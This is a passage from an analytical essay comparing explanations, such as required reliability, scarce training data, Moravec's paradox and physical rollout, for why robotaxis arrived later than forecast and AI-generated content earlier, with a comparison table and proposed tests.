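The first fallacy describes the history of driverless cars well. The cars that finished DARPA's urban race in 2007 had covered about 60 miles. Dividing 3 by a failure rate per mile gives the failure-free miles needed to show, at 95 percent confidence, that a car fails less often than that. A flawless 60-mile run therefore shows only that a car fails less than once every 20 miles. Getting from there to one failure per million miles means doubling the distance between failures almost 16 times. Many spectators saw that the cars could drive and concluded that the hard part was over.

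The name of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" fits the third fallacy, since the product required the driver's constant attention for years. The fallacy's effect on forecasts is harder to show. The name may have misled customers, but Tesla's engineers presumably knew how often the software failed.

The same caution would have produced bad forecasts of generated work. Mitchell's examples of the first fallacy include a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". Whether or not GPT-3 was such a step, people who extrapolated boldly from it and the first DALL·E made better forecasts of the next few years than those who focused on the flaws. Vitor, the commenter who bet against image generators in 2022, judged them by their mistakes that summer and lost the bet. Mitchell also named conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, as technologies that had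 proved much harder to develop than many people expected.

Extrapolation from demonstrations explains many forecasts that expected progress too soon, including Simon and Newell's about music, but none that expected it too late. It also doesn't help predict which demonstrations will lead to practical systems. That requires knowing the failure rate, how fast it is falling and how low it has to go, which a demonstration doesn't show.

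### Building cars and releasing software

Brooks argues that technology enthusiasts were used to deploying software and forgot that cars are physical objects. They imagined driverless cars replacing human-driven ones on unchanged roads. Earlier changes in transport had required canals, railway tracks, paved roads or airports, and he thinks driverless cars would have come much sooner if road-builders had equipped roads for them. His claim about timing can't be tested. Waymo's spread to 15 cities by October 2026 suggests that special roads were not necessary, though they might still have saved time.

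The physical explanation best accounts for errors in forecasts of large numbers of cars. In 2018 Waymo planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over two years. At that pace, even a company with perfect driving software would need 1,000 years to put the 10 million cars forecast by *Business Insider* on the road. A fleet also needs depots, chargers, cleaners and remote staff in each city. A content generator needs data centres, but its users already own phones or computers, so AI-generated microdramas could take over the Chinese market in about a year.

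Production and distribution explain much less about the delay of the first driverless service in a single city, which might need only a few dozen cars. Ford and General Motors already built cars in the millions, so production can't have stopped them in 2019 or 2021. Distribution also doesn't explain the error in the surveyed researchers' date for school essays, because the question was about feasibility, and a machine could meet that standard without any users.

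Permits limit where robotaxis run. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that officials in some of the largest American cities were reluctant to let Waymo operate, citing disrupted traffic and possible loss of driving jobs. Reliability does not explain these objections, which would remain even if the cars never crashed. But Tesla also started slowly in Texas, where regulators required little.

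Liability is a plausible cause, but there is less evidence for it. A lawyer who signs and files a brief with invented precedents is responsible for it, while a robotaxi company, rather than its passenger, is liable for the car's mistakes. The company therefore has a reason to wait that the developer of a writing program largely lacks. However, Ford, Cruise and Tesla mostly gave other reasons for their delays. Liability is also closely tied to reliability, because a company with very few crashes has few claims to pay.

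### Looser tests for driving and stricter ones for creativity

Brooks writes that people originally expected to own a self-driving car, but by 2026 the phrase usually meant a taxi service. The new meaning is easier to satisfy, so it makes the old promises look better. Brin's 2017 deadline for ordinary people to experience driverless cars was about three years early if Waymo's public service in Chandler counts, and at least nine years early if remote help disqualifies the cars.

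In 2023, Frey and Osborne narrowed their claim about creative work to original invention. That made the test harder, and it also makes their old forecast look better. In both fields, later definitions tended to make earlier forecasts look more accurate, although forecasts for driving had been too optimistic and those for creative work too pessimistic.

Definitions can greatly change the size of an error, and whether Brooks was wrong about 2032 depends on them. But they don't explain the main pattern of driverless cars arriving later than forecast and generated content arriving earlier. Ford had no Level 4 car in service by 2021 under any definition, and the 2016 survey defined its test for a history essay in advance.

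### The explanations compared

The table includes the less famous cases, where the explanations disagree most.

| Explanation | Robotaxis, later than promised | Essays and pictures, earlier than expected | Laundry, later than expected | Admired music, later than 1967 | Waymo in San Francisco, earlier than 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required reliability | Fits | Partly: early use, not early ability | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless a safe stop is good enough |
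| Polanyi's paradox | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Moravec's paradox | Fits | Mostly fits | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| Training data | Fits | Fits, with more computing | Probably fits | Partly | No clear bearing |
| Trust in demonstrations | Fits | Fails | Unclear | Fits | Fails |
| Physical rollout | Partly: numbers, not the first service | Partly: how fast use spread | No bearing | No bearing | Fails |
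| Shifting definitions | Partly | Fails | No bearing | Partly: who counts as a critic | Fits, if remote help disqualifies |

Training data does best in the table, partly because the explanation is so vague that almost any failure can be attributed to missing data afterwards. Required reliability does worse in the table but has a better record as a forecast. RAND published its calculations in 2016 and McKinsey named the need to encounter uncommon situations in 2017, when most of the promised dates were still years away.

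### Observations that would separate reliability from data

In driving, the two causes are hard to separate. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles gives its developers 100 failures to study in 100,000 miles. If it fails once every million miles, they need 100 million miles to see as many. Each doubling of reliability doubles the driving needed to observe the next failure, so slow progress is to be expected under either explanation.

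One way to separate the effects of data and required reliability is to compare products that use similar data but must meet different standards. Tesla's products allow a rough comparison, since both drew on recordings from the same fleet. By 2022 Tesla was selling software that steered customers' cars while the customers watched the road, but it had no taxis carrying only passengers until January 2026. The product whose mistakes a driver could correct came years earlier, which favours the reliability explanation, although the software also improved a great deal in between.

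Mistakes in laundry do little harm compared with mistakes in driving, since a robot can drop a shirt and try again. If reliability were the main obstacle to automation, chores like this should have been automated early. Instead, machines missed the date researchers had forecast for laundry, which favours explanations based on scarce training data or on Moravec's argument that movement is hard for machines. A dozen household tasks in which failures do little harm and recordings are few would make a much better test than this one milestone.

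Office work could help show whether data or reliability matters more, because it combines plentiful examples with expensive mistakes. Language models have been trained on many contracts and court filings. If firms soon let models complete such documents without human review, data was the main constraint. If people still check every line the models draft, reliability matters more.

The most direct test of whether scarce data delayed driverless cars would be an experiment inside a driving company. The company could train one version of its software with many thousands of simulated rare events and another without them, then run both on similar roads with a person ready to intervene. If the extra examples caused the distance between interventions to double several times within months, scarce data had been holding the cars back. If both versions improved at the same slow rate, the cause would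 be something else, perhaps the sensors or the learning method.

Even without the experiment, a company could get some evidence by sorting its remote assistance stops by how often each situation occurs on the road. If scarce data is the cause, the stops should be concentrated in rare situations, such as closed ramps and dark traffic lights. If most of them happen at ordinary junctions that the cars have crossed millions of times, more recordings are unlikely to help. News reports can't settle this, because they are more likely to cover a car stuck in a construction site than one that hesitates at a green light.
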